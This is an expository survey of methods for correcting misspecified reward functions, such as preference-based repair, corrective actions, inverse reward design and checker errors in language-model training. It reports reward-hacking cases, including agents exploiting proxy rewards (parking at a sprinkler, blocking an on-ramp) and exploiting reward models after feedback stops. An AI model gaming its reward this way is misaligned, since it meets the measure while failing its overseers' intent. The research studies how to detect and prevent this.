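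A prior with every sign reversed still contains all the information about the task, so it is also an unusually orderly error. Purely random priors are a harder test in this respect, and the agent coped with them too on the manipulation tasks.

The prior also made training less sensitive to errors in the comparisons. The table gives success rates on the button-pressing task, in percent.

| Reward | Evaluator unsure in close cases | 10% of labels wrong | 15% of labels wrong |
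|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 71.8 | 16.0 | 2.3 |
| Hand-written prior and residual | 98.5 | 98.8 | 46.0 |
| Language-model prior and residual | 94.9 | 91.3 | 48.7 |
| Imitation prior and residual | 86.6 | 46.5 | 28.8 |

The unsure evaluator made most of its errors when two clips were almost equally good. The wrong labels in the other two columns affected easy and hard comparisons alike, and no reward function can explain a label that contradicts an obvious difference. Those two columns also used a different preference-learning method and a longer training run, so comparing the table's rows is more informative than comparing its columns.

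In a further experiment, five volunteers provided the comparisons for a window-opening task, with a budget of 400 comparisons. Agents with a hand-written prior again learned faster than PEBBLE and succeeded more often. The interface displayed each clip's total reward as a reference for difficult cases, which makes the experiment weaker evidence about unaided human judgement. In some comparisons, though, most volunteers chose the clip with the lower total because the other movement looked clumsy.

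The researchers then transferred policies from simulation to a physical robot arm without further training. When the task was to pick up a cube and move it to a goal, policies trained with a residual for 600,000 simulated steps succeeded in 85 percent of trials, and policies trained with PEBBLE for as long succeeded in none. In a simpler pushing task, the residual policies succeeded in 70 percent of trials and the PEBBLE policies in 50 percent after 600,000 steps, rising to 95 and 90 percent after 800,000. A program had labelled all the comparisons during training, so the physical trials did not test whether people could have taught the policies.

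### Rewards that encourage the wrong behaviour

Most of these priors were incomplete but led the agent roughly toward the goal. For example, a robot that moves its hand to the button has done part of the task. The racing boat that circled in a lagoon was different because more training on its score brought it no closer to finishing.

To study such cases, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) built four environments with rewards that an agent could exploit. It varied how capable the agents were, for example by changing their network size or training length. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward.

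Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used three environments from this line of work and a harder version of the tomato-watering grid that Leike and colleagues introduced in 2017. For each environment, they also had a *reference policy*, which behaves acceptably but not especially well.

| Task | Fault in the proxy reward | Result of training on it | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set pandemic restrictions | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | Imitates strategies that governments used |
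| Give insulin to a simulated patient | Counts the cost of treatment instead of the health risk | Low costs but poor health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller |
| Control autonomous cars joining a highway | Counts average speed instead of commuting time | Cars block the on-ramp so that highway traffic stays fast | Imitates a few runs of a model of human drivers |
| Water all the tomatoes in a grid | Counts dry tomatoes as watered when the agent is at a sprinkler | The agent stays at the sprinkler | Waters only three of the tomatoes |

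Instead of correcting the proxy reward, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) subtracts a penalty from it that grows as the agent's behaviour moves away from the reference policy. It proves that maximising this difference gives a lower bound on how much the true reward improves. However, the method needs a good reference policy. If the reference is mediocre, a strong penalty keeps the agent from doing much better, while a weak one lets it exploit the proxy again.

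### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead used the reference policy as a source of comparisons. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), repeats five steps:

1. Train an agent on the current reward, which at the start is the unmodified proxy.
2. Record several runs of this agent and the same number of runs of the reference policy.
3. Ask the evaluator to compare every run from the agent with every run from the reference policy.
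4. Sort all the comparisons so far into those that the original proxy ranked correctly and those that it ranked wrongly.
5. Fit a new correction g to all of them and add it to the proxy.

The sorting matters because the loss treats the two groups differently. Writing g(τ) for the total discounted correction along a run τ, the loss is

L = preference loss
+ λ₁ × average of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] over correctly ranked pairs
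+ λ₂ × average of g(preferred run)² over wrongly ranked pairs.

The preference loss is the usual logistic one. The λ₁ term penalises any correction where the proxy already matched the evaluator's preference. The λ₂ term penalises corrections to the preferred run but not to the rejected run, so lowering the reward for the rejected behaviour fixes a wrong ranking with the smallest penalty.

In the robot's case, the proxy ranks looping above finishing, but the evaluator prefers finishing. Raising the reward for finishing by 2.63 would add 2.63²λ₂ ≈ 6.9λ₂ to the loss. Lowering the checkpoint reward by 0.5 fits the evaluator's choice equally well and adds nothing, so it gives the lower loss.

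Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this asymmetry because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that is too high for some bad behaviour. The asymmetry also affects what the agent tries next. In the tomato grid, the reference policy waters three tomatoes, and early in training the evaluator usually prefers its runs to the agent's. With only the ordinary preference loss, the learned correction raised the reward for the squares the reference policy visits, so the agent went to those squares and ignored the tomatoes elsewhere. Lowering the reward for the sprinkler instead leaves the original rewards for the other tomatoes in place, so the agent still has a reason to look for them.

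The proxy can also give too little reward to some good behaviour, and the correction then has to raise that reward. The penalties therefore shrink as the proxy ranks more pairs correctly. Both λ₁ and λ₂ equal 10 divided by the number of pairs it has ranked correctly.

A choice between four rooms illustrates when the method works. Suppose the proxy gives 9 for room A, 8 for room B, 7 for room C and 3 for room D, while the true rewards are 0, 5, 10 and 2. The reference policy always goes to D. The agent first goes to A, the evaluator prefers D, and the correction lowers A's reward below 3. The agent then goes to B. The evaluator prefers B to D, as the proxy does, so the reward isn't corrected again and the agent never tries C.

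If the proxy's rewards for B and C were swapped, the agent would reach the best room after one correction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give examples of both outcomes. They prove that with n options and a favourable proxy like the swapped one, PBRR needs one comparison, while choosing pairs at random takes n/2 on average.

### What the theorems cover

One version of PBRR explores deliberately to avoid getting stuck at a room like B. It tracks which policies could still be optimal given the comparisons so far. If comparing the agent with the reference policy would give too little information, it instead compares the two policies in this set whose difference is most uncertain.

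For this version, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the true return lost because the policies in the comparisons are not optimal. Total regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round tends to zero. The proof assumes that a run's true return is a weighted sum of known features and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. In three small random tasks that met these conditions, regret grew more slowly than √T, although the researchers had to use a much narrower range of uncertainty than the theorem specifies.

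Tracking every policy that could still be optimal is impractical with neural networks, so the main experiments left out the deliberate exploration. The regret bound does not apply to these experiments.

Another theorem covers PBRR without the extra exploration. It guarantees that once the agent's policy stays the same from one round to the next, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The agent's policy is optimal under the repaired reward, so no run of the reference policy scores higher under that reward. If the repaired reward is consistent with every label and the labels are correct, the reference policy's runs are not truly better.

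The theorem requires error-free labels, based on regret, for every possible pair of runs. The experiments used noisy labels that were based on total reward and covered only a sample of runs. The guarantee is also modest, since the agent that stopped at room B would satisfy it.

### Results on the reward-hacking tasks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with five alternatives. One was the penalty method from *Correlated Proxies*, with no new feedback. Two others learned a whole reward from preferences and two learned a residual, with one of each pair using that penalty. The researchers used the true reward to pick the best penalty for each task, an advantage PBRR did not have.

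After two rounds of feedback, PBRR earned a substantially higher true return than every alternative in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, the traffic task, it only matched the method that learned a whole reward from scratch. By the end of training, PBRR matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks, and it always outperformed the reference policy.

These results came from three random seeds. The researchers later added six more for the methods that learn from preferences, and the pattern held. In every task except traffic, PBRR was significantly better than each of the others in at least one round. None of them was ever significantly better than PBRR in any task once feedback had begun.

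Learning a reward from scratch was often unstable, and the tomato grid shows why. The true reward function rewards only the first visit to each tomato. After 1,800 comparisons in which the run with more tomatoes was always preferred, the learned function rewarded every step onto a tomato square, so the agent stayed on one tomato. The designer's proxy already distinguished watering a tomato from standing next to a watered one. A correction could keep that distinction, but learning from scratch had to recover it from the comparisons.

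Removing parts of PBRR showed that both the loss and the choice of comparisons contributed to its performance. With the ordinary preference loss, PBRR performed worse and less stably in all four tasks. Residual methods given PBRR's loss were as data-efficient as PBRR only in the traffic task. Dropping the λ₁ penalty hurt performance most in the pandemic task, and dropping the λ₂ penalty hurt it most in the insulin task. In the other two tasks, PBRR could do without either one.

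PBRR depended less on its other assumptions than its design suggests. In the insulin task, the proxy gives good treatment too low a reward because the treatment costs money, but PBRR still did best. In the tomato grid, the researchers made the proxy penalise three of the nine tomatoes, and PBRR eventually came close to the optimum but needed more comparisons. Replacing the reference policy with a random one hardly affected performance. Contrast in the comparisons apparently matters more than a good example, although the guarantee of doing at least as well as the reference policy means very little when that policy is random.

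The labels are the weakest part of the evidence. A program generated all of them from the true reward by comparing complete runs, or thirds of a run in the insulin task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose complete runs because people seem to judge short clips by regret, which the researchers could not compute in these tasks. In the tomato grid, slightly noisier labels made no difference, but performance fell when they doubled the noise parameter, which would, for example, lower a label's chance of being correct from 90 to 75 percent.

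Making this many comparisons would also be a burden for people. Each round used 361 comparisons in the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison for very short clips. At that rate, one round of the pandemic task would take five to nine hours, and judging two complete pandemic policies would surely take longer than judging short clips.

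New agents trained from scratch on the repaired rewards also performed near-optimally in the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. Longer training maintained performance in traffic and improved it in the pandemic task. In the insulin task, performance eventually declined when training went far beyond the length used during the repair. The Atari agents similarly exploited reward models after people had stopped correcting them. With enough further training, an agent can find behaviour that no comparison has covered. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training the final agent for the same number of steps as the agents used in the repair.

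### Why the residual method struggled here

The residual method had reached 100 percent success on robot tasks, but it did badly in the tomato grid even after a large number of comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues traced the problem to the behaviour the evaluator saw. Their version of the method chose pairs of runs from the current agent, favouring pairs whose outcome the model was least certain about. The agent trained on the faulty proxy headed for the sprinkler and passed at most three tomatoes on the way. The evaluator preferred runs that watered more of these three, so the correction raised the reward for those runs. The next agent went to the same area, and the feedback never covered the tomatoes in the top half of the grid.

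The looping robot would have the same problem in a more extreme form. If it always loops, both runs in every pair are identical, so no number of comparisons can show that finishing is better. Comparing a looping run with a single run from a policy that finishes would show this.

On the robot arm tasks, by contrast, following the prior usually brings the hand close to the object. Some clips then show more progress than others, so the agent learns something about the task from the comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this explains the method's earlier success.

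The reversed priors don't fit this account very well, because a prior that penalises progress should also lead the agent away from useful behaviour. A difference in timing may help explain the result. In *Residual Reward Models*, the clips came from a store of the agent's past behaviour, and the reward changed every 5,000 steps, before the agent could settle into bad behaviour. In the tomato grid, the researchers trained an agent on each new reward before asking for more comparisons. The two studies also used different reinforcement-learning algorithms and clip lengths, and neither tested the effect of timing separately.

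### Preferences from a vision-language model

If people cannot supply thousands of comparisons, a model might be able to. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) used a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to compare videos of a robot. Its reward also has two parts, which are each limited to between −0.5 and 0.5 and then added.

The *formal reward* is a program. GPT-4.1 mini writes four candidates at a time, and during training the software keeps the one that agrees with the most preference labels. Ni and colleagues explain this choice with a hammering task. When they instead selected programs by how well the agent completed the task, the chosen program put a high weight on the nail's position, and the robot hit the nail with the hammer's handle. Checking a program against stored labels is also much faster than training an agent on it.

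The *residual reward* is a neural network that scores camera images. Its training data comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is given a few frames from each of two clips, along with images of the start and the goal, and picks the clip that shows more progress. Gemini also estimates how complete the task is in each frame. The network learns mainly from the choices, and the estimates help determine which frames should get the most reward.

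The software fits this residual to the labels without adding the formal reward, so despite its name the residual is not strictly a correction. Suppose the formal reward is 2 higher for clip A than for clip B, but the label marks B as better. If the residual were fitted together with the formal reward, it would have to score B more than 2 higher than A to predict the label. Fitted alone, it can predict the label by scoring B only 1 higher, and the combined reward then still favours A. CoRe relies on the repeated selection of formal rewards to keep such conflicts rare.

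Ni and colleagues tested CoRe on ten simulated tasks, with three runs each. On the seven tasks with rigid objects, CoRe succeeded 99.0 percent of the time on average, compared with 99.3 percent for the benchmark's own detailed reward, 83 percent for the formal reward alone and 59 percent for the residual alone. In the button-pressing task, the formal reward alone succeeded 59.3 percent of the time and the residual alone 8.7 percent, but together they reached 100 percent. Using stronger models helped much less than combining the two parts. On the hammering task, GPT-5.4 raised the success rate of the formal reward from 54.0 to 54.7 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash raised that of the residual from 49.3 to 62.6 percent, while CoRe reached 97 to 98 percent with the cheaper models.

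Gemini 2.0 Flash, which supplied the preference labels, chose the clip closer to completing the task in 51.5 percent of cases, chose the wrong clip in 15.0 percent and was undecided in the rest. About 23 percent of its choices were therefore wrong when undecided cases are left out, more than the 15 percent of wrong labels that cut success below half in the residual experiments described above. CoRe may have been less affected by wrong labels because a model's mistakes probably cluster where two clips look alike, whereas the earlier experiment reversed obvious choices as often as close ones. CoRe also needed only 500 labels for each rigid-object task.

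Ni and colleagues made the problem easier in two ways. They made the robot arm invisible in the images, which helps the model focus on the object but prevents it from evaluating how the arm moves. They also selected the initial formal reward by task completion, so the method had some access to the true measure of success before it used any preferences.

They then tested the policies on a physical robot arm, after retraining them in simulations that matched the real setup. Over 20 attempts at each task, CoRe opened a drawer 90 percent of the time, turned a dial 70 percent of the time and hammered a nail 80 percent of the time. The best of the other methods succeeded 80, 45 and 35 percent of the time.

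## Simulation experiments: corrections from marked behaviour, corrected actions and the designer's own reward

A preference between two complete runs shows which run is better but not which step went wrong. This is partly why preference-based repair, such as the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, can need hundreds or thousands of comparisons per round. People can often give more specific feedback by pointing to the bad stretch of a run or naming a better action. A programmed reward also contains information about what its designer wanted, because the designer wrote it with certain situations in mind.

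### Marking bad behaviour and saying why

*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) presents ITERS, a method designed for feedback that contradicts the task reward. The agent trains on the task reward for 10,000 or 20,000 steps. The user then watches ten of its highest-scoring episodes, marks the start and end of any stretch of unwanted behaviour, and gives a reason. The reason can be a feature of the state (such as a car's position across the lanes), the actions themselves, or a rule such as "more than five orders in a week".

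The software uses the reason to generate further examples. It keeps whatever the user named, randomises everything else, and so produces 10,000 artificial variants of each marked stretch. A neural network learns from them to predict how often the user has marked similar behaviour. The agent then continues training on

reward = task reward − λ × predicted number of marks,

where the prediction depends on the agent's last few steps. This cycle repeats until the user is satisfied or the rounds run out.

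Gajcin and colleagues call the added term reward shaping, but they intend it to change which policy is optimal, which a potential-based term could not do.

If a user marks the looping robot's lap to the checkpoint and back, each completed lap incurs a penalty of λ times the number of marks, and finishing becomes optimal once this penalty exceeds 0.056. One mark is enough when λ is 0.1, but three are needed when λ is 0.02. A fixed human reward fails if λ is below the threshold in the theory section, but in ITERS a user can make up for a low λ by marking the lap more times.

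The experiments used three tasks, each with a penalty missing from its reward. The table gives the best λ the researchers tried and the average number of stretches marked using that value.

| Task | Missing cost | Behaviour marked | Best λ | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid | Turning | Four turns in a row | 0.1 | 3 |
| Drive on a four-lane highway | Changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | 2 | 123 |
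| Manage a shop's stock | Deliveries | More than five orders in a week | 0.5 | 4 |

On the grid, the task reward penalised each step forward by 1 but did not penalise turning, so an agent trained on that reward alone turned on the spot and never reached the goal. With the best λ, agents in the grid and stock tasks eventually performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In the highway task, total returns hardly differed between the good and bad rewards, so the researchers counted lane changes instead. These fell to the level of an agent trained on the true reward. This shows that ITERS can suppress a marked behaviour, but it gives little evidence about the rest of the driving.

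The best λ was 20 times as large on the highway as on the grid. Grid agents didn't reach the target performance within 50 rounds when λ was 0.05, and they learned more slowly at 0.2 than at 0.1. Gajcin and colleagues suspect that a strong penalty also discourages good actions. They chose λ by hand and hope to adjust it automatically in future.

Two of the tasks needed few marks, but this depends on accurate reasons. A program played the user, marked exactly the behaviour that the task reward had overlooked and always gave a matching reason. Real users might give reasons that are too broad. Even the simulated reason in the highway task is somewhat too broad. The software keeps the car's position across the lanes and randomises the surrounding traffic, so a swerve to avoid a crash looks as bad as a needless one. The experiments included no human users and no competing methods.

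### Correcting single actions

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, asked for a better action instead. The labeller sees a short segment of behaviour, picks a step and says what the agent should have done. Their algorithm, ICoPro, never turns this correction into a reward. It changes the agent's Q-values directly, using the margin loss

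loss = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, corrected action),

where m(a) is 0 for the corrected action and 0.05 for every other action.

At the looping robot's start state, the faulty task reward gives a Q-value of 5 for finishing and 5.26 for detouring. If a labeller corrects the detour to finishing, the loss is 5.26 + 0.05 − 5 = 0.31. Training raises the Q-value of finishing and lowers that of detouring until finishing is 0.05 higher and the loss is zero.

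This avoids having to decide how many points of task reward a correction is worth. The weight λ on an added human reward has to grow when the task reward favours the loop more strongly. A correction means that finishing should rank first regardless, and the loss stays above zero until finishing ranks first.

ICoPro alternates between collecting corrections and two kinds of training. It first trains on the corrections alone, until the agent's top-ranked action matches 98 percent of them. It then trains on the proxy reward with a form of Q-learning, while keeping the margin loss. Q-learning passes values back from each state to the states before it, so a correction also affects behaviour in the steps leading up to it. In states without a correction, ICoPro uses the network's own top-ranked action as a provisional label, which keeps the policy from changing too abruptly.

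The two signals still conflict in this second stage. Q-learning raises the value of detouring back towards what the proxy reward implies, while the margin loss lowers it. Jiang and colleagues weighted the two signals equally, and suggest unequal weights if one is less reliable. The designer therefore still has to choose a weight, but it sets how strongly each signal influences training, not how much reward a correction is worth.

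An earlier method pulls the value of every corrected action towards 1 and the value of the action it replaces towards −1. These fixed targets can conflict with the scale of the task reward. Suppose the labeller recommends finishing the task, and the reward pulls the value of that action towards 5 while the correction pulls it equally hard towards 1. The value settles at 3, so an unlabelled action worth 4 would look better. In the Atari game Boxing, a version of this method with proxy rewards scored 13 points, compared with 62 for ICoPro.

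In the Atari experiments, trained agents served as labellers and corrected at most 1 percent of the steps. Jiang and colleagues set two label budgets separately for each game, and the table shows average scores with the larger one. For labels alone, it shows the score of the better of two imitation methods.

| Game | Corrections | Proxy reward alone | Labels alone | ICoPro | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
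| Boxing | 2,000 | 2 | 25 | 62 | 66 |
| Seaquest | 8,000 | 707 | 790 | 1,275 | 1,072 |
| Alien | 8,000 | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 2,909 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 8,000 | 1,774 | 3,052 | 3,188 | 3,540 |
| Hero | 16,000 | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 | 26,866 |

Combining the signals helped in most games, although in Alien the labels alone did equally well. But these results are weak evidence on whether corrections can repair a wrong reward. The proxy recorded only whether the score went up or down, and the labellers had trained on the same proxy, usually for much longer than the agents they corrected. The corrections may mainly have helped the agents learn faster.

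The highway experiments are a better test of whether corrections can repair a flawed reward. Jiang and colleagues wrote four proxy rewards, two of which only penalised crashes, while the labeller had learned from a reward that also gave credit for speed. With 1,500 corrections, ICoPro came close to the labeller's driving under all four proxies. Agents trained on a proxy alone were unstable and often ended up driving worse. A simpler method without the provisional labels or the separate training on corrections did about as well here, so ICoPro's additions mattered mainly in the harder Atari games.

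The researchers tested the effect of mistaken feedback by replacing some corrections with random actions. ICoPro still performed well when less than a quarter were random. It also usually worked with weaker labellers, who were worse at choosing both which steps to correct and what to do instead. However, adding more corrections from these labellers tended to make the results worse, while adding more corrections from the partly random set did not necessarily. One possible reason is that a weak labeller may repeat the same mistake, whereas random mistakes can average out.

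In a final study, people gave fewer than 500 corrections per task. In Seaquest, the player can rescue divers, which the proxy does not reward correctly. The agent trained with human corrections rescued an average of 3.2 divers per episode, compared with 1.9 when the labeller was simulated and 2.1 for an agent that only imitated the corrections. On the highway, with a proxy that only penalised crashes, the agent drove faster than one trained by imitation alone and crashed in 22 percent of episodes rather than 41 percent. The human corrections added something the proxies lacked, and the proxies made up for the small number of corrections. Combining the two works only if they are wrong in different places. Jiang and colleagues expect that they usually are, but have not worked out when the combination is guaranteed to help.

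### Treating the programmed reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) use no feedback beyond the reward the designer has already written. They treat this proxy reward as evidence about the true reward, assuming that a designer is likely to choose a proxy that produces truly good behaviour in the training environment.

In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it where there is no lava, so her reward is not a meaningful guide to how it should treat lava. If the robot later encounters lava and takes the reward literally, it may drive straight through.

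Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells crossed. Let w be a candidate set of true weights and φ̃ the average feature totals of the behaviour that Alice's proxy produces in training. The probability of w, given the proxy and the training environment, is then

P(w | proxy, training environment) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the proxy, and w·φ̃ is the true return of the trained behaviour if w is right. β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every proxy she could have written, so the formula gives a higher probability to a w under which her choice compares well with the alternatives.

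The training environment has no lava, so the lava total is zero for every proxy, and the weight on lava is always multiplied by zero. The robot therefore remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start, even if Alice's program contains a number for it.

The robot must also plan cautiously, because uncertainty alone does not keep it out of the lava. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, a short route takes four steps and crosses one lava cell, and a safe route takes eight steps. The robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely. On average the short route returns −4 and the safe one −8, so a robot that maximises the average crosses the lava. In the worst case the short route returns −14 and the safe one still returns −8, so a robot that plans for the worst takes the safe route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this worst-case planning.

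They tested the method on grids with no lava in training and 5 percent lava in testing, and measured how often the robot entered it. When the robot had a feature for each terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. In another version, two sensors agreed about every cell in training, but in testing lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The robot could not tell from the training data which sensor mattered, so it cautiously went to a target on which both agreed. The method also helped when the robot had only 50 raw sensor readings and no lava feature. It did less well when the proxy relied on a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

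The method's effect on the looping robot depends on whether the proxy works in training, as the method assumes. Suppose the true reward for the checkpoint is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the designer wrote 1. If the training environment had no checkpoint, both rewards produce the same behaviour there, so they remain equally likely, and a robot that plans for the worst case finishes. But if the loop was available in training, the method treats looping as behaviour the designer wanted. With β at 1 and these two rewards as the only options, the probability that the checkpoint should be worth 0 falls from 50 to about 1 percent, which makes the robot more confident in the mistake the designer needs to fix.

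Booth and colleagues' study of reward designers partly supports the assumption. Many of the rewards that worked in the easiest layout failed in a harder one, as the method assumes, but five of the 30 rewards failed even in the easiest layout.

Cautious planning also keeps a robot away from good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key improvement. According to Gajcin and colleagues, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) asks the designer to choose between reward functions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and infers a common one from them. The algorithm in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) proposes new environments and treats each revised proxy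 as further evidence. This could alert the designer to lava before the robot encounters it.

### Matching an expert without further practice

Sometimes an agent must learn entirely from recordings, because practice would be costly or dangerous. Nobody can then watch a new policy and correct it. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, use a small amount of expert behaviour instead. Their method, Reward Gap Minimization (RGM), adds a learned correction to the recorded reward and solves two problems together:

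- *Find a policy.* The policy maximises the corrected reward, minus a penalty for behaviour that differs from the recordings. The penalty is there because the recordings cannot show what unfamiliar actions would lead to.
- *Adjust the correction.* The software changes the correction so that this policy visits the same states and takes the same actions as the expert, in similar proportions.

If the expert finishes but the correction still leaves looping optimal, the resulting policy spends all its time on moves the expert never makes. The software then keeps adjusting the correction until the policy resembles the expert's. However, the recordings must include some runs that finish, or the penalty would discourage finishing.

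Li and colleagues tested RGM on 12 sets of recordings of simulated walking and running robots, with one expert run per task. They flipped the signs of half or all of the rewards and compared RGM with three standard algorithms for learning from recordings.

| Method | Correct rewards | Half the signs flipped | All signs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 58.2 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| IQL | 59.8 | 32.0 | 14.0 |
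| CQL | 60.5 | 35.5 | −0.3 |
| RGM | 54.1 | 52.0 | 41.9 |

The numbers are average normalised scores under the true reward. RGM lost very little when half the signs were wrong, but did slightly worse than the others when all the rewards were correct. With all the signs flipped, it scored only a little higher than plain imitation of the recordings, at 39.5. RGM also learned from an expert run, which the three standard algorithms do not use, so the table does not isolate the benefit of correcting the reward.

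Flipped signs are also unlike most mistakes designers make, which tend to favour a particular bad behaviour. A more realistic example used an 8 × 8 grid whose reward correctly penalised squares with fire but wrongly penalised others. The corrected reward led the agent to the goal and kept it away from the fire, so RGM had used the correct part of the reward and overridden the rest.

### Asking about what a teacher left unclear

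Even expert behaviour can leave out something important. Suppose a person shows a robot how to carry coffee and keeps the cup upright every time, but passes the laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was concentrating on the cup, because both explanations predict the same demonstrations.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use this variation to find features the teacher has neglected, which vary more between demonstrations than those the teacher controls carefully. Since some features naturally vary more than others, the software compares each feature's variation with simulations in which an agent either pursued or ignored that feature. A language model helps to filter out irrelevant features. The robot then says which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations.

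The follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), uses preference comparisons instead, since the person has already struggled to demonstrate these features. Before the first question, the robot keeps what it learned about the carefully demonstrated features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of movements whose comparison should most reduce its remaining uncertainty about the reward, and can tell the person which feature to focus on.

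In simulations with two kitchen and desk scenes, the revised beliefs improved the reward of the chosen movements over standard question selection by 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten. Telling the simulated person what to focus on had mixed effects. With one neglected feature, performance peaked early and then declined, because the answers showed how to treat that feature but not how to balance it against the others.

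Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two tasks under all four combinations of old or revised beliefs, with or without an explanation. Revising the beliefs and adding an explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, and the two together helped more than either alone. Some participants liked knowing what to focus on, but one was unsure how much priority to give it. The researchers supplied the correct list of neglected features, so this study tested the questions but not the robot's ability to work out what to ask about.

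Participants reported much less physical effort than an earlier group that had guided the robot's arm by hand (3.8 against 31.7 on a standard workload scale), but their overall workload was not significantly lower.

### Adding reasons to a weighted human reward

Reasons can also help when the designer adds a learned human reward to the task reward. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, people compared 350 pairs of paths for a simulated off-road vehicle and chose reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model learned to predict both the choices and the reasons. The researchers also tried penalizing large rewards and abrupt changes between steps. The table shows, in percent, how often the vehicle reached its goal without a collision and how often its paths were preferred by three annotators who didn't know which method had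 produced them.

| Reward model trained on | Success, λ = 0.1 | Success, λ = 0.2 | Preferred, λ = 0.1 | Preferred, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7 | 65.0 | 33.1 | 23.1 |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 66.6 |
| Choices, with penalty | 75.0 | 81.7 | 68.3 | 81.8 |
| Choices and reasons, with penalty | 78.3 | 73.3 | 67.2 | 80.0 |

The penalty alone did about as well as the penalty and reasons together, without requiring anything more from the annotators. This fits the theory, since many step-by-step rewards can explain the same choices, and the penalty favours small, smooth ones, which are less likely to disrupt the task reward when the two are added.

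In a separate evaluation, the task reward alone gave a success rate of 67.5 percent, so a human reward learned only from choices brought no clear benefit. The task reward already penalised collisions and passing close to obstacles. The experiment therefore shows how feedback can refine a fairly good reward, but not whether weights of 0.1 or 0.2 would outweigh a bad one.

### What each method asks and assumes

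| Method | What the person provides | What it assumes about the existing reward |
|---|---|---|
| ITERS | Marks on bad behaviour, with reasons | Its faults produce behaviour that a person can recognise and explain |
| ICoPro | Better actions at selected steps | Its errors and the labeller's are mostly in different places |
| Inverse reward design | The reward and the environment it was written for | It produces good behaviour in that environment |
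| RGM | At least one expert run | Very little, but a better reward gives better results |
| Targeted questions | Demonstrations, then comparisons | The reward learned from demonstrations is reliable for features the teacher controlled carefully |
| Reason-guided reward | Comparisons with reasons | It is good enough for a modest human reward to correct |

The choice between these methods depends partly on when the fault becomes visible. ITERS and ICoPro can correct a loop that a person sees during training, but not a drive through lava that first appears after deployment. Inverse reward design can protect against the lava, but it would treat the loop as intended behaviour.

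Marking behaviour requires less expertise than correcting actions, because a passenger can recognise dangerous driving without knowing which action would have been better. RGM needs someone who can perform the whole task, though perhaps only once. Inverse reward design requires no further work from the designer, but the robot needs an accurate record of the environment in which the designer tested the reward.

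## Language-model experiments: partial credit and incomplete checks

In most of the simulations described so far, the experimenters knew where the reward was wrong because they had put the fault there. Developers who train language models on verifiable rewards use a program to check each answer. The program makes mistakes, and the developers rarely know where they are.

### How a check can be wrong

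A maths checker compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. If the reference is "1/2" and the model writes "0.5", a simple checker may reject the correct answer, a *false negative*. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of such mistakes. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 percent were correct. In another, four common checker configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of reference answers rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms.

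Unit tests are incomplete, so they tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong programs (*false positives*). The original tests for MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, accepted 15.3 percent of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although only about half of these programs were wrong.

Some developers use a language model to judge answers. On one set of 500 maths problems, a model judge accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4 percent of correct ones. With either kind of check, a lucky guess can earn full reward.

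### How a mediocre answer can crowd out the best one

Shang and colleagues analysed how reward errors affect *policy gradient* training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. It makes answers more likely if they earn more than the model's current average, and less likely if they earn less. In their simplified version, each possible answer has a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. Training changes the score at the rate

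probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward).

The second factor is the answer's advantage. Because of the first factor, an excellent answer that the model rarely gives has little influence on training.

In one simulation, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8 and three bad answers have −1 each. The model starts with a 5 percent chance of giving the best answer, 50 percent for the mediocre one and 15 percent for each bad one, so its average reward is zero. The table shows how fast each answer's score changes at first, with these rewards and with the mediocre answer's reward wrongly set to −1.

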